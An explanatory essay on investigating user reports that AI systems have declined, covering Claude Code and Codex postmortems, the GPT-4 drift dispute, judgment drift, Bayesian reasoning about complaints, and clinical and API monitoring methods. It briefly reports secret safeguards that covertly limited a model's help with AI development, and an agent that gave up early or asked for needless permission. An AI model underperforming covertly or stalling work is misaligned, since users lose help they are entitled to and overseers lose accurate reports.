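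Anthropic's employees use Claude Code, but in early 2026 many of them were using a version for testing new features, so their experience was with a different harness from the one customers had. According to Anthropic, two unrelated experiments made the lost-reasoning bug hard to reproduce. One concerned how the servers queued messages and ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested a version built for customers.

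Anthropic has promised that more of its employees will use the exact public version. This should help them notice faults that affect every user of that version. Employees would also have to work the way the affected customers do to notice a fault that depends on an idle session.

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that normal software tests often miss the effects of changes to a harness. The researchers tested 35 successive releases of another coding harness, Qwen Code, on the same 50 programming tasks while keeping the model fixed. They found no significant improvement in the share of tasks solved, although later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. The project's automated checks had missed every drop in quality that they examined in detail. Changes to context management, the part of the harness that selects the history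 the model receives, were among those most often associated with a decline. Anthropic's lost-reasoning bug arose partly in the same kind of component.

With only 50 tasks, the study could easily miss a difference of several points between two particular releases, and the links it found between components and declines are correlations. Still, it shows that the cost and behaviour of a coding assistant can change considerably while its model stays the same. Ben Sghaier and colleagues note that users usually blame the model for such changes. The five harnesses they surveyed each averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, so several changes can easily overlap before anyone has evaluated the first.

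### Measurements by users

Anthropic wrote both postmortems, and outsiders cannot check its traffic shares or internal test results. Some users collected evidence in 2026. The best-known audit came from Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip company AMD, whose team used Claude Code for complex engineering. InfoQ reports that she analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had moved from reading files before editing them towards editing first. TechRadar adds that an automatic check for behaviour such as giving up early or asking for unnecessary permission found no violations in early March, but about ten a day afterwards.

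Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, thanked Laurenzo for the analysis but disputed its main conclusion. VentureBeat reports that he said one change she cited only hid the model's reasoning from the screen without reducing it. That objection applies to her claims about how deeply the model reasoned, but less to her counts of edits and early stops, which record what the program did. However, those counts could also have changed because her team had moved on to different work, and there was no comparison group.

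Cherny also named two changes that had probably affected users: the lower default effort and a move on 9 February to "adaptive thinking" as the default for Opus 4.6. The move to adaptive thinking is not among the three causes in the postmortem. Laurenzo had dated the decline to February, before any of those three changes. Her team may therefore have noticed an effect that Anthropic's published explanation leaves out, though the dates alone don't establish this.

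Other users described changes in their own work. In *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*, StanAngeloff reported having to add more and more rules to the file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads, especially since mid-March. This is clearly an operational change, but the report is one person's recollection, posted in a discussion of other people's complaints.

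Some outside measurements were simply wrong. A widely shared post in April claimed that hallucinations by Opus 4.6 had risen by 98% on a benchmark called BridgeBench. Okoth (2026), in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’*, reports that the two results came from test sets of different sizes, and that results on the tasks common to both had hardly changed. His article appeared on 13 April, when, by Anthropic's dates, none of the three changes was in force. (Users who had not yet installed the update of 10 April could still have had the lost-reasoning bug.)

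Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes a steadier source of evidence, an independent tracker that runs the latest Claude Code release on programming tasks every day. Its developers built it in response to the 2025 postmortem. It avoids the problem of staff using a different version, but it needs many tasks to give a precise result. With 50 tasks a day and a pass rate near 50%, the margin of error on one day's result is about 14 percentage points. If its tasks run without interruption, it also cannot detect a fault that appears only after an hour's pause.

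### What users suspected

On 16 April, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported speculation, shared by many users, that Anthropic was deliberately weakening Claude to save money or to free computing capacity for its next model. The company confirmed the lower effort setting but denied that limited capacity was the reason. According to Fortune (2026), some users felt "gaslit" by its response to their complaints. The postmortem, published on 23 April, confirmed the decline that these heavy users had noticed. It did not support their theory that Anthropic was deliberately trying to save capacity, though one of the three changes did deliberately trade some quality for speed.

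Two months later, Anthropic did limit Claude for a small group of users without warning them. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) reports that for the first two days after Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 in June, hidden safeguards restricted the model's help with developing advanced language models. Anthropic estimates that the safeguards affected about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It withdrew them on 10 June, and a company representative later called the secrecy a mistake.

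If quality on those requests had also dropped 20 points, the overall success rate would have fallen by 0.006 points. Detecting that drop from the average would take about 700 million scored requests from each period, so only people doing that kind of work had a realistic chance of noticing.

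## When people report a decline that cannot be confirmed

Anthropic eventually found causes for the complaints about Claude in 2025 and 2026, but that may not be typical. In August 2025, the company announced that a botched upgrade had degraded some of Claude's answers. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, thought this notable because complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded, though he based this on his impression rather than a count.

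A complaint that nobody can confirm may still be right, because the investigators may have tested the wrong thing. It may also come from a user whose tasks or standards have changed while the system stayed the same.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

By July 2023, many users had been convinced for a couple of months that OpenAI's GPT-4 was getting worse. A widely viewed post claimed that OpenAI had lowered the model's quality to save computing costs, which the company denied. Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were noticing more of the model's flaws now that the novelty had worn off. He also complained that OpenAI changed its models without release notes, so outsiders had little to check their impressions against.

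That month, Chen, Zaharia and Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which seemed to confirm the decline. They compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5. They asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told them to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. They also tested the models on 50 easy programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. The share of GPT-4's answers that the site accepted exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%.

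Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) then pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the first test were prime, so the right answer was always yes. They ran the same test on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. They reported that the March version of GPT-4 almost always called a number prime and the June version almost always called it composite. The March version often listed the possible divisors without checking any of them.

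On a test set of only primes, a model that calls every number prime scores 100%, and one that calls every number composite scores 0%. Both score 50% on an equal mix of primes and composites. Accuracy on a primes-only test can therefore fall by nearly 100 points because the model's usual guess changed, even if neither version can recognise a prime.

The programming result also depended on how the researchers scored it. The prompt asked for code only, but the June version put formatting marks before and after its code, so the site rejected the whole answer. In a later version of their paper, Chen and colleagues removed this extra text and rescored GPT-4's answers.

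| GPT-4 version | Accepted as written | Accepted without the extra text |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 52% | 52% |
| June 2023 | 10% | 70% |

On this evidence, the June version was probably no worse at programming and may have been better, although a rise of 18 points is only nine problems out of 50. Someone who copied code out of a chat window would have had little reason to complain, but someone whose software ran the model's answers directly would have seen those answers fail nine times out of ten.

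### Lost capability and changed behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) explain such results by separating what a model can do from what it does in response to a particular prompt. A model gets most of its capabilities from pre-training, which takes months and costs so much that a company does not repeat it for the same model. Fine-tuning afterwards is cheaper and more frequent, and can strongly alter behaviour. They found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any capability, and said in slides from October 2023 that users needed slightly different prompts to elicit its capabilities.

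This is a good correction to the claim that GPT-4 had become less intelligent, but it does not mean users imagined their trouble. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a change in behaviour can affect users much as a loss of capability would, because people spend a lot of effort finding prompts that work for them. When those prompts stop working, the system has changed for its users in practice, even if rewriting the prompts could recover the old performance.

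The later version of Chen and colleagues' paper gives an example of how small such a change can be. They told GPT-4 to answer yes or no inside square brackets. Compliance fell from 99.5% with the March version to 0.5% with the June version, because the June version used the brackets but capitalised the first letter of the answer. A program looking for an exact match would have rejected nearly every answer from the June version.

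Other software worked better after the update. In a question-answering program built with the LangChain toolkit, the share of GPT-4's answers that exactly matched the correct one rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. The March version had at least sometimes found the right answer but failed to put it in the format the program required. Two developers could therefore have accurately reported opposite effects from the same update.

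Chen and colleagues also checked whether randomness could explain one of the changes. The June version of GPT-3.5 answered 27% of the questions in an opinion survey differently from the March version. When they ran each version twice, its answers differed on 2.8% of questions for March and 7.0% for June, so most of the 27% was a real difference between versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews this study and several later ones and notes that none of them states how small a change it could have detected.

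Neither side tested the work that users had been complaining about. Chen and colleagues tested fixed versions that OpenAI offered to developers, using tasks that were easy to score. They showed that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, which partly supports the users, but not that OpenAI had weakened the model to save money. Zaharia confirmed that they were not suggesting this.

### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

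Two years later, OpenAI faced similar complaints. After it launched the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025, more and more users said publicly that Codex, its coding agent, was performing worse. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports that neither the team's own use of Codex nor its top-line metrics immediately supported these complaints. The company still assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full time.

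OpenAI's team first made complaints easier to trace. A new version of the feedback command let engineers follow a problematic conversation through the company's systems to the exact hardware that produced it, and the team was soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. All OpenAI employees switched to the setup that customers used. The team also removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn parts of the software on or off, to reduce the number of possible causes. A separate group spent a working week proposing explanations for the reported decline, and either rejected each one or fixed the problem it found.

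| What the team examined | What it found |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Slightly worse results on some older machines, which OpenAI removed |
| Long sessions | Worse results the more often Codex had summarised the conversation |
| File editing | After a failed edit, the model sometimes deleted the file and created it again |
| Choice of words | A bug made the model switch languages in mid-sentence, in under 0.25% of sessions |
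| Format of requests | Two extra newline characters, with no effect on performance |
| Recent prompt changes and web search | No contribution to a decline |

OpenAI found no conclusive evidence of a large issue that would explain a consistent decline. It blamed small faults and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of which its new features had encouraged.

The summaries show how a feature can do this. When a session nearly fills the text limit that the model can take in at once, Codex has the model summarise the conversation and continues from the summary. A growing share of sessions used this process, called compaction. Suppose Codex completes 80% of tasks in sessions without compaction and 70% in sessions with it (invented figures). If the share of tasks in sessions with compaction rises from 10% to 30%, the overall success rate falls from 79% to 77%. A programmer who used to start a new session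 for each task and now lets one run all day would see a drop of ten points, although the model is the same.

Users had also been connecting more outside tools to Codex, though the number of turns and the amount of text per session had stayed fairly steady. The descriptions of those tools take up room in the text that the model reads, which might be one reason more sessions needed compaction. OpenAI's tests led it to recommend simple setups and short, focused conversations. A user who connects five new tools in a month and then finds Codex less reliable may mistakenly blame an update for a real decline.

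OpenAI's conclusion does not show that nothing was wrong. The company gives no sample sizes or margins of error for its tests, and does not say how much the older hardware or the repeated summaries reduced quality, so outsiders cannot judge whether the small faults together were enough to explain the complaints.

### A fault that the search missed

One fault was apparently present throughout the investigation and for two months afterwards. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a user called johnzfitch describes how he traced it and reported it to the project on 8 January 2026.

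When Codex started, a security routine deleted certain environment variables that tell other programs where to find shared libraries. A program that could not find its usual library often loaded a slower one, or ran its calculations on the main processor instead of the graphics chip, rather than stopping with an error. In johnzfitch's test, a matrix calculation took about 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it. Users who relied on standard library locations would have noticed nothing.

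He dates the first affected release, version 0.43.0, to 1 October 2025. In October, OpenAI tested every version from 0.40 to the latest and found no decline. Those tests could have included the faulty releases without revealing the slowdown if none of the tasks depended on the deleted settings. OpenAI also checked complaints that tasks were taking much longer, and found that its own response times had improved. But the slow calculations ran on users' machines after the model had responded, so those response times could not include them.

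The evidence comes mainly from johnzfitch. By his account, OpenAI merged a fix the day after his report and thanked him for a "detailed investigation and write-up" in the release notes for version 0.80.0. This supports the existence of the fault but not every figure he gives. He gives timings for the matrix calculation, but not for his claim that some work on graphics chips became 100 to 300 times slower, and he does not estimate how many people the fault affected. The fault also cannot explain the first complaints, which began around 15 September, two weeks before the release he identifies.

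OpenAI found the causes of some later complaints much faster. In July 2026, it released the model GPT-5.6 Sol and a redesigned product, ChatGPT Work, and users complained about lost features, degraded workflows and quickly exhausted usage limits. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch*, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux acknowledged within about a day that some workflows with several agents had regressed. Much of the rest came from the interface, which made it too easy to choose the settings that used up limits fastest. Users said that Sol in its highest reasoning mode exhausted their limits much faster than GPT-5.5, while the company's chief executive said that Sol was up to 54% more efficient at agentic coding. Both claims could be true if users had moved to a higher setting without realising how much more of their limit it would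 use.

### Standards that widen as faults become rare

Even when a system and the work stay the same, a person may begin to judge the output differently. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated one way this happens. In the study, 21 Harvard students viewed 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each dot was blue. At first, half of the dots came from the blue half of the range. For some students, this share then fell in steps to 6%.

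Students who kept seeing as many blue dots as before judged dots the same way at the end as at the start. Those for whom blue dots became rare began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Levari and colleagues varied the experiment to try to prevent this. The shift still occurred when they told people that blue dots would become less common. It also occurred when they asked people to be consistent and offered $10 to each of the five most consistent, although the money seems to have weakened the effect. The same happened with more complex judgements. As threatening faces became rare, people began to judge neutral faces as threatening more often, and as unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

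Something similar could happen to a person who uses an improving chatbot. Suppose that out of every 100 answers, 10 contain a serious error and another 20 are clumsy, and the user counts only the serious errors as bad. An update then reduces the serious errors to 2 and leaves the clumsy answers unchanged. If the user now counts half of the clumsy answers as bad, she finds 12 bad answers in 100 instead of 10. She could sincerely report a decline even though the update removed most of the serious errors.

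The experiments do not establish that people would see a decline in a system that is improving. Levari and colleagues measured how participants classified single items, not whether they thought that blue dots had become more common. A smaller shift in judgment would only make the user underestimate the improvement. The effect also worked in reverse, as people called fewer borderline dots blue when blue dots became more common. Someone whose AI system is getting worse may therefore tolerate more of its minor faults and report too few of them.

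Feedback can reverse the effect. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), 51 people recruited online judged similar dots under two conditions. In both, the share of blue dots dropped abruptly from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people called more of the dots blue after the drop, as in the earlier study. When they learned after each dot whether they had been right, they called fewer of them blue. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed, so the change was in how readily they called a dot blue.

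Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they are saying yes less often and compensate by saying it more, while people with feedback notice that many of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious about saying yes. A programmer who runs every piece of code gets more feedback than an editor who judges whether a chatbot's prose has become worse. Quick feedback, which is also one of the conditions for reliable expert intuition, should therefore make a report of decline less likely to come from widening standards. It may also make people miss more of the faults that remain. In an earlier experiment that Lyu and colleagues cite, people searching simulated X-rays of luggage missed considerably more weapons when weapons became rare.

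None of these participants were experts judging their own work, and dots are much simpler than code or medical images. The studies give a reason to doubt remembered standards, but they do not show how far practitioners' standards move over months of use.

### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found a different kind of shift among people with relevant experience. They asked nine software engineers, machine-learning scientists and others who had built products with language models to design automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. Participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud while marking the model's answers as good or bad.

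Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them had required everything the model picked out to be a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, both decided it was enough if most items were. Some participants changed earlier grades. One twice marked an answer as bad only to stay consistent with previous grades, despite not thinking it was bad. Another could not decide whether a company's name should count if it had appeared only as a hashtag, and said it was "hard to know until you see it".

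Shankar and colleagues use the term "criteria drift" for a problem they observed: people need criteria to grade answers, but they discover some of those criteria by grading. Their study was small, and no participant graded for longer than an hour or followed a deployed system over time. The researchers doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the particular answers they saw, and a new model would produce different answers.

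This differs from what happened with the dots because a changed criterion may be an improvement. A clinician may realise only after reading 200 AI-written summaries that they should always state when a drug was stopped. Her later, stricter grades are better than her earlier ones, but comparing the two sets would not show whether the summaries have become worse. To find that out, she would have to regrade old and new summaries by the same rule. Criteria drift also does not always produce complaints. The two participants who relaxed their rule about proper nouns would have graded the same answers more generously later.

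The same problem affects automatic evaluations based on people's grades. If a team adjusts an automatic grader to match what its experts wanted in January, the grader may keep giving good scores in June while the experts object to something they have since learned to look for. The experts then disagree with the score even though the system has not changed. One participant asked whether keeping such checks up to date would mean repeating the entire process.

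People can also infer too much from a few failures. Shankar and colleagues cite research in which users with little prompting experience abandoned potentially good prompts after a single bad answer. They also cite a study in which people formed very different impressions of the accuracy of two AI systems that were equally accurate but made different kinds of errors. An update that exchanged one kind of error for another could therefore look like a decline, or an improvement, to someone judging accuracy by impression.

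### How much a surge of complaints proves

Suppose a system really declines in 5% of weeks. Complaints surge in 90% of those weeks and in 20% of the others, when users may be reacting to a news story, a changed screen or one another's posts. The table shows what to expect over 1,000 weeks. In the last row, a team also runs a blinded test in each week with a surge, comparing old and new answers without knowing which are which. The test is positive in 80% of real declines and in 5% of other cases.

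| | Real decline | No decline | Share that are real declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weeks | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Weeks with a surge | 45 | 190 | 19% |
| Surge and a positive blinded test | 36 | 9.5 | 79% |

Most of the real declines here coincide with a surge in complaints, but only 19% of surges (45 ÷ 235) reflect a real decline, because weeks without a decline are far more common. This is still almost four times the rate for all weeks, so a surge is a good reason to run the test. After a positive result, the probability of a real decline is 79% (36 ÷ 45.5). After a negative result, it is just under 5%, about what it was before anyone complained.

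The complaints still matter after the team has run the test. If it tested every week and ignored complaints, only 46% of the positive results would be real declines, compared with 79% when there has also been a surge. (This assumes that a false surge does not make a false test result more likely, which blinding helps to ensure.)

The result depends heavily on the starting rate. If a vendor has just replaced the model, and such updates cause a real decline one time in five, a surge in complaints raises the probability of a real decline from 20% to 53% before any test. A team with an accurate change log can therefore learn more from the same complaints than a team without one.

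Complaints are also stronger evidence when people make them independently. If users read each other's posts and complaints surge in 45% of the weeks without a decline, the probability of a decline after a surge drops from 19% to less than 10%. A thousand people who repeat one viral claim provide less evidence than a few who each noticed the same specific fault in their own work.

A negative test lowers the probability of a real decline only if the test could have detected the fault. In the case johnzfitch describes, tasks that never used the deleted settings would have given the same results with or without the fault. If such a test is positive 5% of the time whether or not there has been a real decline, a negative result after a surge in reports leaves the probability of a decline at 19%, the same as before the test.

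## Monitoring that makes use of practitioners' reports

A practitioner's report that a system has changed is a kind of measurement. Practitioners can miss a real change or report one that did not happen, and a monitoring team can estimate how often by recording the outcome of each report. Suppose clinicians at a hospital use an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In one year, their reports lead to 12 investigations, and the team confirms a change in three. Investigated reports are then right about 25% of the time, although with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 57%.

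Missed changes are harder to count because no one reports them. The team has to look for changes in the vendor's change log or through random checks of notes, and then look up whether anyone had complained. It should also tally each claim separately, since a clinician may be right that the notes have become shorter but wrong about why.

Even accurate reports can come late. Dolin and colleagues warn that a decline may already have done significant harm by the time clinicians detect it. This is a good reason to use reports alongside statistical monitoring rather than in place of it.

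### What a report should contain

A report that "the scribe has got worse" gives an investigator nothing to look up. Anthropic says that users who sent in conversations through its feedback command, or posted specific, reproducible examples, ultimately allowed it to find and fix the three Claude Code faults of 2026. A short form can collect similar details from practitioners.

| What to record | Why the investigator needs it |
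|---|---|
| Time, product version and settings | To identify the configuration that produced the output |
| The input and output, or an identifier that leads to them | To replay the case |
| What the reporter expected instead | To tell an error from a change of style |
| What the reporter had to do about it | To measure the operational change |
| When it began and roughly how often it happens | To compare it with the change log and decide how many cases to test |
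| Whether the reporter had already heard others complain | To judge how independent the report is |

Recording the version is difficult when the system runs on someone else's servers. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned identifiers, but only two published a central list of which version each general name currently refers to. From May 2024, DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions of its model. None of the nine companies included the route a request had taken in its responses, so customers could not have recorded which requests went to Anthropic's misconfigured servers in 2025.

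A hospital can at least ask for a dated model version where the vendor offers one, and log its own prompts and settings. It should record the version, prompts and settings with its test results. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that an audit result doesn't show whether the provider has since replaced the audited model.

### When to open an investigation

A team that investigates every complaint will run out of time, and a team that chooses case by case may investigate only the complaints it already believes. Setting a rule in advance for which complaints to investigate avoids both problems.

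Suppose the hospital's clinicians send an average of two reports a week about missing content when nothing has changed. If they report independently, six or more reports will arrive in about one week in 60. If a fault triples the average to six, a team that investigates whenever it gets six or more reports in a week has a 55% chance of starting in the first week and an 80% chance of starting within two.

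The threshold can be lower just after an update, when a real change is more likely. With a threshold of four reports, the chance of starting an investigation in the first week rises to 85%, but a week without a fault also leads to an investigation 14% of the time. That may be acceptable for a month after each release, though not all year. The team should count the people reporting rather than their messages, so that one persistent clinician cannot reach the threshold alone.

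Some reports should prompt a review without waiting for more to accumulate. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends a review whenever someone reports serious harm or a known failure reappears, with effort proportionate to the risk.

### Replaying the reported cases

The investigator's next step is to rerun the reported cases, but comparing them with the old version's output can make an update look responsible for errors it didn't cause. Suppose the old and new versions of the scribe both omit a follow-up instruction in 20% of attempts, at random. A clinician reports an omission, and the investigator runs the same recording through the old version, which includes the instruction 80% of the time. The new version would probably include it on a second attempt too, because the clinician reported this case only after the first attempt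 had gone wrong.

To correct for this, the investigator can run both versions the same number of times and leave the original output out of the count. By the formula given earlier, about 12 runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate on that recording from 20% to 70%, though an exact test for such small samples needs a few more. If the rate has risen only to 40%, the same chance of detection requires about 80 runs of each version.

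When only the new version fails in the replay, the update is the likely cause. When both versions fail equally often, the weakness may be old but newly noticed, or the consultations may have changed. When neither fails, the original fault may have been a chance error, but the replay may also have left out whatever caused it. For example, a test in a new session would never have reproduced Claude Code's loss of reasoning, which occurred only after an hour's pause. The investigator should therefore mark such a report "not reproduced" and keep it in case similar ones arrive.

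### A blinded comparison with the old version

Replay can show that a version fails on particular cases, but not whether it is worse overall, because the cases come from people who were looking for faults. To judge overall performance, the team needs a fresh sample of ordinary cases and a stored copy of the old model and its harness to compare against.

Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a way to compare a changed clinical system with the current one when deciding whether to replace it. The cases come from a sealed set not used in development. The assessors do not know which system produced which output, and the team sets its acceptance criteria beforehand. Once the team uses the results to guide revisions, the set is no longer independent, so a team that investigates often will need new cases.

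In the scribe example, clinicians might read 40 pairs of notes and pick the worse note in each pair. The two versions would each draft one note per pair from the same consultation, and the notes would be shown in random order. If the versions are equally good, each would be picked as worse about 20 times, and the chance that either would be picked 27 or more times is less than 5%. If the new version is worse in 70% of pairs, the team has about a 70% chance of seeing it picked that often. If it is worse in 60%, the chance is only 21%, and the team would need about 195 pairs to raise it to 80%. Finding no significant difference in 40 pairs is therefore weak evidence against the report of a clinician who has read thousands of notes.

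Measuring how long the clinicians take to correct each note also helps. They may like two versions equally even though one takes more work to correct, and the original complaint was often about that extra work.

Blinding fails when assessors can recognize a version by its flattery or doubled length, so the team should ask them to guess which version they are reading and check how often they are right. Assessors also disagree with one another. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three specialists judged which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. Their agreement was only slight to fair, although all three had the same transcripts and guidelines. Several clinicians should therefore rate each pair, at least in a subset, before anyone treats one person's preference as correct.

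To look for a change in the world, the team can run the frozen version on last year's consultations and this year's, then have clinicians rate the two sets of notes, mixed together, without knowing which year each note came from. Comparing two versions on today's cases cannot detect such a change, because it may affect both versions equally.

### Turning a confirmed report into a test

Once the team has confirmed a fault, it can write a test, run it on stored outputs to find when the fault began, and rerun it on later versions. The team also needs to check that the test detects the fault. Suppose clinicians have confirmed that the scribe now omits instructions to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. The obvious test is to have a second language model grade each note for completeness, and the team would need to check that it gives lower grades to notes without those instructions.

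An automated judge may miss facts that have been left out of a note. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which eight judge designs detected added or altered content well but did little better than chance at telling an intact note from the same note with one fact removed. Telling the judge to check completeness did not solve the problem. Detection partly recovered only when the judge checked each fact in the transcript against the note. The team should therefore delete known facts from good notes and count how many of the deletions its new test finds.

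### Detecting a change from outside

A hospital that uses a vendor's model through an API may not know when the vendor has changed it. Researchers have developed tests that check whether a model still produces answers with the same probabilities as before. These tests do not measure quality, but they allow the hospital to record unannounced changes in its change log, which helps it decide how much weight to give complaints. In the earlier calculation, a surge of complaints raised the probability of a real decline to 19% in an ordinary week and to 53% just after a model update.

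Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two samples of answers to the same prompts. One can come from the vendor's interface last month and the other from the same interface today. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token, and then calculate

distance = average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

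If two old answers match at 12 positions on average, two new ones match at 12, and an old and a new one match at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. For an unchanged model, it would be close to zero. To find out whether chance could produce a distance of 6, the tester shuffles the "old" and "new" labels many times and recalculates the distance each time.

The method assumes independent answers and identical settings in both periods, and it can detect only changes that affect answers to the chosen prompts. With an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, it had a median power of 77.4% against several alterations, such as compressing the model's weights or watermarking its text. It had much less power to detect a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

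In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The measured distance between a service and the published weights was only moderately related to differences in accuracy on a programming test, so a large distance is not good evidence of a decline. One of the researchers, Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose tested services all passed. The paper discloses this and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

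*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper method that uses log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. The method sends the letter "x", requests one token in reply and records the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. These fluctuate slightly between requests, so the method compares averages over many requests. It could detect a change as small as one step of further training. But it requires an interface that returns log-probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many vendors, did so.

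Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) remove that requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the response. At the lowest randomness setting, the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, but even a tiny change to its weights can make it return the same token every time. Three samples from an even tie will all match by chance a quarter of the time, but the chance of this happening on all of five such prompts is only about 1 in 1,000. The researchers found usable prompts for 78% of 131 services.

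The table compares the methods on small, deliberate changes to open models. AUROC is the chance that a changed model produces a larger test statistic than an unchanged one. The costs are for hourly tests at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Method | What the tester needs | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing whole answers | Sampled text | 0.67 | $146 |
| Tracking log-probabilities | Log-probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
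| Tracking near-ties | One token of text | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The last row comes from the 2026 study, which used more models, so the comparison is approximate. In that study, comparing whole answers at the lowest randomness setting reached 0.88 for $67 a year, so the older method looks less weak than it does in the table. The group that developed the two cheaper methods also built the benchmark.

Log-probability tracking flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 live services in just over four months. None of the four providers contacted about earlier suspected changes confirmed one; two did not reply and two declined to give details. The near-tie method flagged eight lasting changes among 53 live services in 23 days. A public changelog directly confirmed one of these, in which Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. The other alarms may also be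 correct, but nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate without the vendors' records.

These tests would have been little help with many of the faults described earlier. If 0.8% of requests go to a faulty server and routing is independent, a day of hourly tests has an 82% chance of never reaching it. The Claude Code faults of 2026 did not affect direct use of the model, so a test through the API would not have found them. Vendors can also make testing harder through their terms of service, which restricted benchmarking or might discourage outside evaluation at six of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined.

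A hospital that uses a model with public weights can also check the vendor's answers against a copy it runs itself. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that compares each answer from the vendor with about 100 answers from such a copy. The vendor cannot change the customer's copy, but few hospitals have the hardware to run a large model.

### Disagreement between clinicians and an automated judge

One vendor's software drafts notes for more than a million consultations a week, far more than clinicians can review. Vendors and hospitals therefore use AI judges to score the notes, and a team may then monitor a judge's average score. If the judge fails to detect omissions, that score will stay steady even as the notes leave out more.

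Abou Mrad and colleagues propose monitoring how often clinicians disagree with the judge. Clinicians would review a random sample of notes without seeing the judge's verdicts, and a CUSUM chart, which adds up small departures from normal, would track the disagreements. Suppose they review 100 notes a week and normally disagree with the judge on 10. The standard deviation is then three notes. By the averages given earlier, the chart would signal after about ten weeks if disagreements rose to 13 a week and stayed there, and after about four weeks if they rose to 16.

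The paper proposes this but reports no trial of it. The idea has precedents in medicine, where researchers have used risk-adjusted CUSUM charts to track surgeons' results. Unlike a surgical death, which is a recorded fact, a disagreement depends on the judge and the clinician as well as on the note. Abou Mrad and colleagues say that the feasibility and benefits of their evidence requirements need testing.

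The total number of disagreements can also stay the same when the judge changes in a dangerous way. Suppose the judge normally passes three bad notes in 100 and rejects seven good ones. If it starts to pass eight bad notes and reject only two good ones, there are still ten disagreements, so the chart does not change. It seems safer to keep one chart for missed problems and another for false alarms. Neither chart will detect errors that the judge and the clinicians both overlook, so the proposal includes further checks on a sample of the cases where they agree.

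A signal from the chart could mean that the scribe has got worse, that the vendor of the judge has updated it, or that the patients are different. *Who Drifted* (2026) distinguishes the first two by having the judge repeatedly grade a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. If its grades on those items change, the judge has drifted. The method worked on general collections of chatbot answers and summaries, but the paper did not test it on clinical notes. The method also assumes that the human labels remain valid, which may not be true if clinicians' criteria have drifted in the way Shankar and colleagues describe.

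### What the laboratories promised

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI promised to treat personality and reliability as possible reasons to block a launch, and to act on qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions before release, and to announce even subtle updates. These measures address what went wrong, since the company had launched the update even though its testers had voiced unease.

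Hands-on testing later led OpenAI to act on the creature words in GPT-5.5, but that was a minor matter and doesn't show whether the company would hold back a version that users liked. A count of the launches OpenAI has delayed over testers' concerns, with what it found each time, would be much better evidence.

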